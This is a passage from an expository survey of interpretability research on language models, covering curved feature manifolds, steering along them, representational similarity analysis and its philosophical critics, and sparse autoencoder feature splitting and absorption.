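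Ten dictionary elements followed the same curve. Each was active over a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and for most counts two were active at once. The ranges were wider at higher counts, so the model distinguishes 10 from 20 characters more sharply than 110 from 120. *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on open models, also found elements that respond most strongly at a particular position in the line, and reports that automatic labels often miss their role in counting.

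Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve's shape as a compromise. Giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would keep them distinct but waste dimensions, while placing them all along one direction would make neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart. A curve that ripples through a few dimensions lies between these extremes. A side effect is what the researchers call ringing, in which the cosine between two counts' vectors falls below zero and then becomes positive again as the counts move apart. Two distant counts can therefore have vectors that point in somewhat similar directions, which is another reason to measure distance along a curve.

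To decide whether a word fits, the model has to compare the current count with the line's width, which it represents on a separate curve. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate one curve relative to the other. Suppose, for illustration, both curves are circles on which each character takes up 2 degrees. A count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. If a head rotates the count by 16 degrees, the two vectors line up and their dot product is largest, so this head responds most strongly when eight characters remain. Other heads use different offsets, and together the heads give a more precise estimate of the remaining space. The model represents this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly orthogonal subspaces, where a linear boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

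In one prompt, the limit was 50 characters, the line had reached 42, and the next word was "aluminum". The word needs nine characters with its space, so the model should start a new line. Gurnee and colleagues changed the count by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for another:

*h′* = *h* − μ₄₂ + μ*c*.

They did this in three neighbouring early layers, at the last two tokens. Changing only the six dimensions that contain the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. In a separate test, they removed the curve's leading dimensions. This made the model's predictions much worse than removing random dimensions did, but only where the next token was a line break.

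The two experiments give good evidence that the model uses this small subspace for counting and little else. They give weaker evidence about the exact shape of the curve, because every point the researchers inserted was an average for a real count. A similar experiment in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) suggests that the most visible shape may not carry all the information. Removing only the plane and axis of the helix had little effect on ordinary lines, although errors increased as lines became wider.

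### Steering along a curve

If a concept's values lie on a curve, adding a fixed vector moves an activation in a straight line and may take it off the curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared moving activations in a straight line with moving them along the curve in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day is four days after Monday. At layer 28, they averaged the activations for questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages.

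The researchers fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. When the right answer is Friday, the model gives most of the probability to Friday and some of the rest to Thursday and Saturday. The outputs for the seven days therefore form a loop too. Distances along the activation curve closely matched distances along the output curve, while straight-line distances between activations matched less well.

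To steer from an activation *h*₀ to another, *h*₁, along a straight line, the researchers inserted the points

(1 − *t*)*h*₀ + *t**h*₁

as *t* rose from 0 to 1. For the other route, they moved in equal steps along the fitted curve. On the way from Monday to Thursday, the curved route made Tuesday and then Wednesday the most likely answer. On the straight route, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

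They measured how unnatural the outputs were by their distance from the output curve. The distance between two sets of probabilities *p* and *q* was

−log(√(*p*₁*q*₁) + √(*p*₂*q*₂) + …).

For example, if a normal output gives Monday 80% and its neighbours 10% each, an output split equally between Monday and Thursday overlaps with it only on Monday, so the distance between the two is −log √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.46. The table shows the average departure along each route and the correlations between distances.

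| Answers | Correlation with output distances: along the curve / straight line | Departure from normal outputs: along the curve / straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 |

On average, the straight route departed from normal outputs 2.8 times as far as the curved route. Both routes begin and end at the same activations, so the curve helps only with the values in between, such as 50 when moving an age from 36 to 91. It has no advantage for someone who only wants the model to say Thursday.

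Some of the advantage is also built into the comparison, because the curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, and inserting those should produce Tuesday and Wednesday. The researchers therefore ran the test in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it, without requiring those activations to follow the activation curve. The paths they found were closer to the activation curve than straight lines were, with an *R*² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.78 against 0.23 for letters. For ages, the *R*² was only 0.47 against 0.24. Many different activations could have given the same outputs, so this agreement is more informative than the smooth transitions.

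The jumps on the straight route suggest that by layer 28 of this 32-layer model, the loop bends through enough dimensions to behave partly like a set of separate directions. If the loop were a flat circle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday would pass closest to Monday's ray, then Tuesday's, Wednesday's and Thursday's. If the seven days had perpendicular directions, the midpoint would contain equal parts of Monday and Thursday and nothing of the days between. This interpretation fits the extra bends that Modell and colleagues saw in three dimensions, and it means that a loop in a two-dimensional plot doesn't reliably show what lies on the straight line between two of its points.

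Features can also lie on curved surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long random walk between neighbouring squares, from which it learned the layout. They fitted a curved surface to the activations and could steer along its rows or columns with little effect on the other coordinate. They also trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Halfway along a straight route between two positions, the predicted image showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car, while along the curved route the car moved smoothly up the hill. Distances along the activation curve and the output curve had a correlation of 0.99 in this network, but this is weak evidence because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities from the activations' distances to the average for each position. The predicted images are better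 evidence because the network produced them itself.

In all of these tasks, the researchers fitted the curves using what they already knew about how the values were related, so steering along a manifold has the same limit as Modell and colleagues' tests of distance. In the language tasks, the model's answer was also a value of the concept, so its outputs showed the order of the values directly. Wurgaft and colleagues say that the method has not been tested on concepts such as refusal and sycophancy, which affect whole responses in subtler ways and may not have a curve or surface at all.

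## Matching features by their pattern of relations

Projections, steering vectors and cosines all compare vectors within one activation space. Two networks with different numbers of units don't share an activation space, so researchers can't measure the angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. Within a single network, the features for "boiling water" and "100 °C" may also point in unrelated directions, even though the concepts are related. In both cases, researchers can instead compare how each feature relates to the others in its set. If "boiling water" relates to other kinds of water as "100 °C" relates to other temperatures, the two features have the same position in their sets.

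### Similarity between similarities

In 1970, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that a mental representation need not resemble what it represents. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) repeats their example of a square, whose mental representation doesn't have to be square but should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. Shepard and Chipman called this a second-order isomorphism. An isomorphism is a one-to-one matching that preserves relations, and this one is second-order because it relates two sets of similarities rather than an object and its image.

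Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, built a method on this idea for neuroscience. They wanted to test computational models against recordings of brain activity, but that seemed to require knowing which unit of a model corresponds to which recording channel. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) makes this unnecessary. It has three steps:

1. For each system, record a vector for every item in a shared list and calculate the distance between every pair of vectors. A list of *n* items gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distances.
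2. Rank the distances in each system from smallest to largest and correlate the two rankings.
3. Shuffle the item labels in one system, correlate again, and repeat many times to find out how often a wrong matching scores as well as the real one.

The usual measure in the second step is Spearman's rank correlation. If there are *N* pairs without ties, and δ is the difference between a pair's two ranks, it equals

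ρ = 1 − 6 × (the sum of δ²) / (*N*(*N*² − 1)).

Suppose that network A has two units and places "dog" at (0, 0), "wolf" at (1, 0), "cat" at (0, 2) and "car" at (5, 5). Network B has three units and places them at (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2), (0, 3, 0) and (6, 3, 2). The distances are:

| Pair | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| dog–cat | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| wolf–cat | 2.24 | 3.61 |
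| cat–car | 5.83 | 6.32 |
| wolf–car | 6.40 | 6.71 |
| dog–car | 7.07 | 7.00 |

The order is the same in both columns, so ρ is 1, although the distances differ and the networks have no axes in common. If we swap the labels "dog" and "wolf" in network B, ρ falls to 0.89, and if we swap "dog" and "car" it falls to −0.14. Four labels can be assigned in 24 ways, and only the correct one gives a ρ of 1. A random assignment would match perfectly about 4% of the time, which is why real studies need more than four items.

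In *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023), Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues used RSA to compare language models with the human brain. They compared word vectors from 14 models in three families with brain scans of people reading or listening to stories that contained the same words. The larger the model, the more strongly the distances between its word vectors correlated with the distances between the corresponding scans. In another test, they fitted a linear map from the brain data to a model's space and looked up the words nearest to each mapped scan. In the best cases, the right word was among the ten nearest about 25% of the time, compared with less than 1% by chance. An older, simpler set of word vectors reached about 6% on one of the two collections of scans.

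Two systems can show high agreement and still work in different ways. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues attribute contradictory findings about brains and image classifiers to researchers drawing mistaken conclusions about mechanisms from RSA scores. For example, if every animal in a set of photographs stands on grass and every vehicle on a road, a network that classifies shapes and a network that classifies backgrounds could produce nearly the same table of distances. Adding photographs of cars on grass would distinguish the two networks.

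### Content as a position in a state space

Philosophers argued about this kind of comparison before interpretability existed as a field. Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a region in a space whose axes stand for properties. In his example of faces, one axis might be the width of the nose, and faces that look alike lie close together. He illustrated the idea with three axes but thought that people probably need at least twenty. Two people hardly ever have exactly the same beliefs about anything, so it is hard to say when they have the same concept. Churchland's proposal seemed to solve this old problem, because their concepts could still be similar if they lie at similar positions.

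Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore (1999) rejected the proposal in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, objecting that closeness depends on which axes someone chooses. If we replace the axis for nose width with one for the weight of the face's owner, the distances no longer predict which faces look alike. They also ask what gives an axis its meaning. If "dog" gets its content from its position along axes such as redness, redness must get its content in some other way, because placing it in a further space would raise the same question about that space's axes. Churchland answered that an axis gets its meaning from causal links with the world, such as the one between red things and the representation of red. Fodor and Lepore reply that a causal link with dogs could then give "dog" its content too, so its position in the space would not be needed to explain that content.

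Their best-known objection concerns people whose spaces have different axes. Suppose one person believes that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. Only the first person's space has an axis for closeness to Guadalajara. Churchland measures similarity along shared axes, so his theory gives no measure of how similar the two concepts of Nebraska are.

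Laakso and Cottrell (1998) compared such spaces in *How Can I Know What You Think?*. They trained several small networks on the same categorisation task but encoded the inputs differently. They compared the distances between activations in one network with the corresponding distances in another, and found that the networks had arranged their activations similarly. They later reported the same result for networks with different numbers of hidden units. Churchland called this a decisive answer to the challenge.

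Fodor and Lepore reply that Churchland has confused activation space, whose axes are neurons, with his semantic space, whose axes are properties such as the width of a nose. Even if we could match every region of one activation space with a region of another, we would still have to show that matched regions have the same content.

They are right that this step needs an argument, but they go too far in claiming that nobody can define similarity between networks of different dimensions. A distance is a single number however many axes the space has, so the comparison between two units and three in the table above is well defined. Laakso and Cottrell solved that part of the problem with a method that measures how alike two arrangements are, though it does not determine what either one represents.

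Another of Fodor and Lepore's objections applies to any method that replaces sameness with a degree of similarity. Zircons are similar to diamonds, but someone who wants a diamond may not want a zircon. Two things are always similar in some respect, and explanations of behaviour often depend on which one. A high correlation between two arrangements likewise does not identify the property they both follow.

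### Describing each item by its anchors

RSA gives one score for two whole sets. Relative representations, which Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, give a new description of every single item. The researchers choose a list of reference items, called anchors, and replace an item's activation *e*(*x*) with its cosine similarities to the anchors' activations:

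*r*(*x*) = (cos(*e*(*x*), *e*(*a*₁)), cos(*e*(*x*), *e*(*a*₂)), …, cos(*e*(*x*), *e*(*a*ₖ))).

With *k* anchors, an item's relative representation has *k* numbers, however many units the network has. Suppose one network places two anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and an item at (3, 4). The item's cosines with the anchors give the relative representation (0.6, 0.8). A second network has the same arrangement, rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in length, so the anchors are at (0, 2) and (−2, 0) and the item is at (−8, 6). The coordinates are different, but the cosines are still 12/20 = 0.6 and 16/20 = 0.8.

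This lets researchers join the first part of one network to the last part of another without further training, provided the last part was trained on relative representations. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), which includes this work as a chapter, reports that these combinations work across networks with different random starting weights and designs, and even across languages.

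The method requires both networks to receive the same anchors, or anchors that someone has already paired, such as sentences and their translations. The number of anchors also matters. With (1, 0) as the only anchor, the points (3, 4) and (3, −4) have the same description, 0.6, and telling them apart requires a second anchor off that axis. Moschella and colleagues say more research is needed on how the choice of anchors relates to what the descriptions can express.

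Relative representations also depend on the choice of inner product, because they use cosine similarity. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) replaces fixed anchors with learned ones and the ordinary cosine with a whitened inner product.

### Distances through the space and along the surface

All these comparisons depend on which distances they use. *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) distinguishes extrinsic similarity, which compares how two manifolds lie in activation space, from intrinsic similarity, which compares distances and angles along the manifolds themselves. A flat sheet of paper and the same sheet rolled into a Swiss roll are very different extrinsically but identical intrinsically, because rolling doesn't stretch the paper.

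Suppose each point on the sheet has coordinates (*s*, *t*), with *s* running from 0 to 6, and we roll the sheet into an open tube by sending each point to (cos *s*, sin *s*, *t*). Two points with the same *t*, one at *s* = 0 and the other at *s* = 6, are 6 apart on the flat sheet, but after rolling, the straight line between them is only 0.28 long. Points at *s* = 0 and *s* = 1 are 1 apart on the flat sheet and 0.96 apart after rolling. RSA with straight-line distances would therefore rank these two pairs in opposite orders on the sheet and the tube, and report a mismatch.

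Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino's alternative, metric similarity analysis, looks at small steps. The matrix *J* holds the derivatives of the activation with respect to *s* and *t*, and *G* = *JᵀJ* gives the squared length in activation space of any small step on the sheet. For both the flat sheet and the tube, a step's squared length is the change in *s* squared plus the change in *t* squared, so the two have the same *G*. To compare two networks at a point, the researchers find the directions in which the ratio of their squared lengths is largest and smallest. With λ₁ for the largest ratio and λₘ for the smallest, the difference between the networks is

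1 − √(λₘ/λ₁),

which they average over the whole manifold. If a second network stretches *t* threefold and leaves *s* alone, the ratios are 9 and 1 and the difference is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If it stretches both threefold, the difference is zero.

In their experiments, common methods gave high similarity scores between networks trained in the "rich" regime, where they learn new features, and networks trained in the "lazy" regime, where they mostly keep the features they started with. Metric similarity analysis distinguished the two. This is a good reason to measure intrinsic distances when studying the manifold itself, but extrinsic distances are still useful. A later layer computes weighted sums of the activations, so whether two ends of a rolled sheet lie side by side affects the next step of the computation.

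Brown and Farivar argue in *The topology of representational geometry* that standard RSA, which compares distances between pairs, cannot capture the overall shape of a representational space. They use methods from computational topology that can detect it.

### Water words and Celsius temperatures

Cowley and colleagues used RSA to compare two sets of concepts in the same network, Gemma 2 2B. One set contains 18 expressions for water, such as "snow", "steam" and "boiling water", and the other contains the temperatures from −20 to 110 °C in one-degree steps. For each concept, they computed a difference-of-means vector from 72 prompts, each with one continuation that expressed the concept and one that didn't. The texts about water gave no temperatures in numbers, and the texts about temperatures didn't mention water.

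They then compared differences between these vectors, which they call moves. The move from "icy water" to "boiling water" is

*m* = *v*("boiling water") − *v*("icy water").

The subtraction again cancels whatever the two vectors share. The researchers gave every water word a nominal temperature, such as −10 °C for ice, 55 °C for hot water and 105 °C for steam. Moving from "icy water" to "boiling water" then corresponds to going from 1 °C to 100 °C.

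The water words form three series: states of water, kinds of precipitation, and water with an adjective. The researchers took moves only within a series and always from colder to warmer, which gave 49 moves and 1,176 pairs of moves. For each pair, they calculated one minus the cosine between the two moves, first among the water words and then among the corresponding temperatures. They never measured an angle between a water vector and a temperature vector for this score. For example, if the move from icy to boiling water is more like the move from cold to hot than like the move from cool to warm, the score depends on whether the move from 1 to 100 °C is also more like the move from 8 to 55 °C than like the move from 15 to 35 °C.

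At layer 10, the rank correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.62. When the researchers shuffled the water words' temperatures, the correlation averaged 0.31 and was below about 0.41 in 95% of shuffles. The probability of reaching 0.62 by shuffling was at most 0.0002. With Fahrenheit temperatures, the correlation was also 0.62, and the shuffled average was 0.30.

The shuffled average is well above zero because of how moves are built. Suppose that *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃ and *u*₄ are perpendicular vectors of length 1, so that the set has no interesting arrangement at all. Two moves that start from *u*₁ have the dot product

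(*u*₂ − *u*₁)ᵀ(*u*₃ − *u*₁) = 1,

and each move has length √2, so the cosine between them is 1/2. The cosine between the move from *u*₁ to *u*₂ and the move from *u*₃ to *u*₄ is 0. Moves with a common starting point are therefore similar in any set, and shuffling the words doesn't change which moves have one. The meaningful comparison is between 0.62 and 0.31, not between 0.62 and zero.

Matching moves had an average cosine of only 0.07, so the agreement doesn't come mainly from a direction for "warmer" that both sets use. Neither set has a single such direction of its own, since the average cosine between two moves was 0.16 among the water words and 0.24 among the Celsius temperatures. A sparse autoencoder would not have revealed the connection either. None of the 20 dictionary elements most associated with "boiling water" was among the 20 most associated with 100 °C. Across all matching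 pairs, the overlap between the lists was 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely above the 0.012 for pairs that didn't match.

The researchers supplied the pairing themselves. There are about 6 × 10¹⁵ ways to pair 18 words with 18 temperatures, too many to try, so they tested the pairing that a person with ordinary knowledge would expect. The result confirms that this pairing fits much better than random ones, but it doesn't show that the pairing is the best. Someone with unlabeled vectors could not work out the pairing from the published score.

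The two sets might also match because of the order of the numbers and not because of heat, since the texts for different Celsius temperatures followed the same templates and differed only in the number. Vectors for prices from 1 to 100 dollars might match those for the water words nearly as well. The Fahrenheit result doesn't rule this out, because converting Celsius to Fahrenheit keeps the order. Comparing the water words with numbers unrelated to temperature could rule it out.

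Another weakness is that many of the number vectors had little effect when the researchers added them to the model's activations. At layer 10, only about 40% of the Celsius vectors scored at least 0.5 on a steering scale with a maximum of 2. Removing the concepts with the weakest vectors did not change the conclusion about temperature, though the test has lower resolution with fewer concepts.

### Metaphors and professions

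Cowley and colleagues used three metaphors for a test that didn't involve numbers: argument is war ("attack" and "criticise", "weapon" and "evidence"), ideas are food ("digest" and "comprehend"), and importance is size ("tiny" and "negligible"). They built each vector from literal uses of the word, so the texts for "attack" described armed assaults and never arguments. In Gemma, the arrangement of the vectors on one side of each metaphor matched the arrangement on the other side better than 95% of shuffled pairings did, at all four layers they tested.

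The results for size and war also held at every tested layer of two much larger models, OLMo 3.1 32B and Qwen3 32B. The evidence for the food metaphor is weak. It held at two layers in one of these models and three in the other, and at layer 10 of Gemma it stopped being significant when the researchers removed a single pair whose vectors didn't steer the model. The "argument is war" metaphor held up best, and it is also more informative than size or temperature because its concepts don't lie on an ordered scale.

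Even there, a random shuffle may be too weak a baseline. The correct pairing mostly matches actions with actions ("retreat" and "back down") and people with people ("ally" and "supporter"), while a random shuffle pairs actions with people and objects. If a model separates actions from objects in every domain, the correct pairing would score higher than a shuffled one even if the model didn't represent the metaphor. Shuffling the actions only among themselves, and the remaining words only among themselves, would be a stricter test.

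Matching moves in the metaphors had small average cosines, between 0.07 and 0.25, but all were above the 95th percentile for shuffled pairings, so the two sides have a little direction in common. Comparing the concepts' vectors instead of the differences between them detected temperature and size in Gemma but missed the other two metaphors.

The same method mostly failed on professions. The researchers compared five professions with six roles each, matching, for example, doctor, patient and clinic with lawyer, client and law firm. Only two of the ten pairs of professions beat their shuffled baselines at layer 10. Cowley and colleagues suspect that professions lie too close together for the moves to cancel everything unrelated to the roles, but they say models may instead treat these analogies differently. Six roles also give few moves to compare.

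They suggest that models keep related domains in similar arrangements because this lets the model compare them with a simple map. For example, attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku rotate the curve for a character count towards the curve for a line's width. They add that they have shown only a correlation, and that showing whether a model uses these arrangements would take the same kind of detailed tracing.

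### How many labellings an arrangement allows

Suppose that two arrangements match perfectly and that we know the labels in neither. The distances can then tell us which matchings are possible, but there may be more than one. Let a network place the seven days at equal intervals on a circle of radius 1, and number Monday 0 and Sunday 6. The distance between days *j* and *k* is

2 sin(π|*j* − *k*|/7).

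Moving every label *s* places around the circle replaces *k* with *k* + *s*, wrapping from 6 back to 0, and leaves every distance unchanged. Reversing the order before moving the labels replaces *k* with *s* − *k* and also preserves the distances. There are seven choices of *s* in each case, so 14 labellings give exactly the same table of distances, and all of them would get a perfect RSA score.

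The number of surviving labellings depends on how symmetrical the arrangement is:

| Arrangement | Possible labellings | Labellings that keep every distance |
|---|---|---|
| Four points on a line at 0, 2, 3 and 6 | 24 | 1 |
| Four evenly spaced points on a line | 24 | 2 |
| Four points at equal distances from each other | 24 | 24 |
| Seven evenly spaced points on a circle | 5,040 | 14 |

If points are spaced unevenly along a line, we can identify each one from its distances to the others. If "mammal", "bird", "reptile" and "fish" were the corners of a regular tetrahedron, those distances would all be equal and couldn't show which was which. The circle lies between these cases. Its distances rule out 5,026 of the 5,040 possible labellings, but any of the seven points could still be Monday.

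A few known labels are enough to identify the remaining points. If we know which point is Monday, only two labellings are possible, one for each direction around the circle. If we also know which point is Tuesday, only one is possible. The anchors in a relative representation serve the same purpose, because we know from the start how they correspond across the two networks.

Adding alternatives can also break a symmetry. If we add a point for "weekend" halfway between Saturday and Sunday, roughly where Mistral 7B places it, that point has closer neighbours than any other, so it can't change places with a day. Only two labellings remain, the correct one and one that swaps Saturday with Sunday, Monday with Friday, and Tuesday with Thursday. The days are never exactly evenly spaced in real networks, which might remove even this ambiguity, but researchers who rely on small irregularities have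 to show that these are not noise.

### Newman's objection

If a set is large and irregular enough, the distances between its members may allow only one labelling. Even then, they may still not settle what the set represents, for a reason the mathematician Max Newman gave in 1928. He was criticising Bertrand Russell's view that science gives us knowledge only of the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that if we know only that some relation with a given structure holds among a collection of things, we know almost nothing about them except how many there are.

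Suppose we assign any seven coins to the seven days of the week, one to each day, and call two coins "adjacent" if their days are consecutive. Under this relation the coins have exactly the structure of the week, however they lie on the table. We can do the same with any seven activations in any network. Every labelling works in Newman's argument because nobody has fixed the relation in advance, whereas for the circle we fixed the distances first and found several labellings that preserve them.

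Li and colleagues reply that their result is not trivial because they fix the relation. They compare words' nearest neighbours in a model with their nearest neighbours in the brain data, and those might not have matched. This is a good answer for representational similarity analysis (RSA) in general, since a shuffled baseline would be pointless if every matching succeeded. The answer is weaker when researchers can choose the inner product, the layer and a fitted map between the spaces after seeing the data, because each choice makes a match easier to find. Cowley and colleagues avoided fitting a map partly because doing so in high-dimensional spaces can produce apparent structure that isn't there.

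Fixing the relation makes a match informative, but it doesn't make one structure represent the other. The readings of two thermometers on the same wall rise and fall together, but neither thermometer represents the other. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a correspondence gives a system's internal states content only if the system exploits it and doing so explains why the system succeeds at some task. The standard example is the rat hippocampus, where cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to have strong connections to each other. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses those connections to find a short path to a goal, and this works because the connections match the layout of the surroundings.

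Williams applies this condition to colour words. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that the distances between colour terms in BERT and two other language models partly match the distances between the colours in human perception. The match could be a coincidence, or it could exist only because colours correspond to something else that actually explains the model's behaviour. For example, people might use the words for similar colours in similar sentences, so a model that tracked only word use would still acquire distances that resemble those between colours. Williams thinks that text-only models may still represent the world, but that a matching set of distances is not enough to show it.

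A network can use a relation between vectors only if some operation responds to it. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory points out that attention heads calculate dot products between vectors for different words, so later steps can use the relations between them. He contrasts this with older recurrent networks, which compress the text into one running vector and have no operation that compares the vectors of separate words. On his account, giving similar things similar vectors may make a network more robust to noise, but the relations between the vectors represent nothing until a computation acts on them.

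Requiring that the network exploit the relation answers Newman's objection, because the network's own operations then determine which relation counts. The relation we defined on the coins has no effect on anything the coins do. The requirement also lets researchers test a philosophical question by intervening on the network. In Mistral, moving an activation to another day's position on the weekday circle changed the model's answer to match, which is evidence that the model exploits the circle. Researchers have not yet run this test on the water words and temperatures.

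Arithmetic on the days of the week removes only part of the circle's symmetry. Suppose a network adds days by rotating points around the circle. If we move every label forward by one day, "three days after Friday is Monday" becomes "three days after Saturday is Tuesday", which is also true. If we instead reverse the labels around Monday, the original statement becomes "three days after Thursday is Monday", which is false. The arithmetic therefore rules out the seven reversed labellings and leaves the other seven. The network's connection with words decides between those. The token "Friday" in a prompt sends the activation to one particular point, and another particular point raises the score of "Monday" in the output.

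Fodor and Lepore would ask why such connections shouldn't then give every day its content separately, without the circle. In a trained network they might, since each of the seven days has its own token. But the example shows that they don't have to, because once one point is connected with "Monday", the arithmetic is enough to identify the other six.

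## Why the list of features changes with the method that finds it

In the studies of weekdays and water words, researchers chose the alternatives themselves. A sparse autoencoder produces its own list, which depends on the size of the dictionary, how many elements can be active at once and even the random starting weights. Researchers who identify an element by its neighbours therefore need to check whether it would have the same neighbours in another dictionary.

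### One element becomes several

A larger dictionary often replaces one element with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. An element for mathematics, for example, may split into elements for algebra, geometry and so on. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting using the first letter of a word, where the right answer is always clear. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at that word. They trained a linear probe for each letter and looked for matching elements in dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 elements from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs.

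In one of these dictionaries, two elements matched the probe for L. One was active on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens that start with a capital "L". To detect such splits automatically, Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier on the best single element, then on the best two, and so on, and measured the improvement in the F1 score:

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

Here *P* is the classifier's precision and *R* is its recall. If half the L tokens are lowercase, a perfect lowercase element has *P* = 1 and *R* = 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. Adding the capital element raises the F1 to 1. The researchers counted any rise of more than 0.03 as a split.

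When an element for "starts with L" splits into one for lowercase "l" and one for capital "L", the two together still cover the letter, so Chanin and colleagues don't consider the split a serious problem. But the alternatives to "starts with L" were the other 25 letters, whereas the closest alternative to lowercase "l" is now capital "L", and no single element represents the letter.

### When a specific element takes over

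A harder problem appeared with the letter S, where an element that looked like a good detector of words starting with S missed the word "short". The element, number 6510 in a layer-3 dictionary, had an F1 of 0.81 and was active on most such words. It was inactive on "short" even though the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Element 1085, which responded to variants of "short", was active instead.

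Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and it results from the SAE's training objective. Suppose *s* and *t* are perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and the word "short", so the activation on "short" contains *s* + *t*. A dictionary with the elements *s* and *t* reconstructs this sum using both elements at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with the elements *s* and (*s* + *t*)/√2 reconstructs it just as accurately using only the second element at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the "starts with S" element is inactive on "short".

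The second dictionary works only because "short" always starts with S. If *t* sometimes occurred without *s*, the dictionary would have to subtract *s* to rebuild it, and an SAE's strengths can't be negative. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. They also proved that this absorption lowers the training loss.

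Absorption also changes the angle between the two elements. Their cosine is 0 in the first dictionary and 0.71 in the second, although the network's activations are the same. A researcher who labelled "short" by its neighbours would find "starts with S" nearby only in the second dictionary.

In Gemma, element 1085 had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main element's, but it was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting it to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than setting any other element to zero. When the researchers first removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore represents "starts with S" on the word "short" and uses it to spell the word, so absorption is a fault in the dictionary's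 list and gives no reason to doubt the feature.

The absorption rate is the number of cases like "short" divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. They think their measure underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if one element has a much larger effect than all others and the main elements are completely inactive. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token. Absorption may explain some of the missed passages in Turner, Jermyn and Batson's study of brain sciences, where narrower elements were often active instead of the highlighted one.

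### Stitching two dictionaries together

Even if small dictionaries are too coarse and large ones split and absorb features, one size might still give the right list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members have no smaller parts). They devised one test for completeness and another for atomicity.

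The first test, SAE stitching, adds an element from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the element adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and the researchers call it novel. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary probably had that information already. For example, if an activation contains a direction at strength 1 and both dictionaries have an element for that direction, the combined dictionary reconstructs the direction at strength 2.

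Leask and colleagues applied the test to eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 elements. Trying every combination was impractical, so they used a rule of thumb: adding a new element usually helped if its highest cosine with any element in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, and usually did harm otherwise. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 elements in the second-smallest dictionary were novel compared with the smallest. Adding the novel elements reduced the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%.

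One novel element was active on the phrase "make sure". The closest elements in the smaller dictionary had cosines of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 when this element was inactive to 3.29 when it was active. The larger dictionary's error rose less, from 2.23 to 2.52.

The remaining elements largely repeated information that the smaller dictionary already had. Adding them would count that information twice, so Leask and colleagues used them to replace the smaller dictionary's similar elements, swapping whole groups when one element resembled several. By adding the novel elements and then swapping the others, they could turn one dictionary into the next larger one, and each step improved the reconstruction on average. The same procedure worked on two Gemma dictionaries, though the useful threshold there was 0.4.

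Stitching shows that the smaller lists are incomplete. Error was still falling at the largest size, from 1.21 with 49,152 elements to 1.14 with 98,304, although this doesn't show that a complete list is impossible. Lower error shows only that an added element carries information about the activations that the smaller list missed. It takes a separate test to find out whether that information is a concept the network uses.

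### The parts of "Einstein"

Some elements in the larger dictionaries resembled several elements in a smaller one. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary of six elements could rebuild a blue square from "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine could give each coloured shape its own element and use one element per object instead of two, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The network would then appear to use Thorpe's local code, with one unit per object, even though it represents colour and shape separately.

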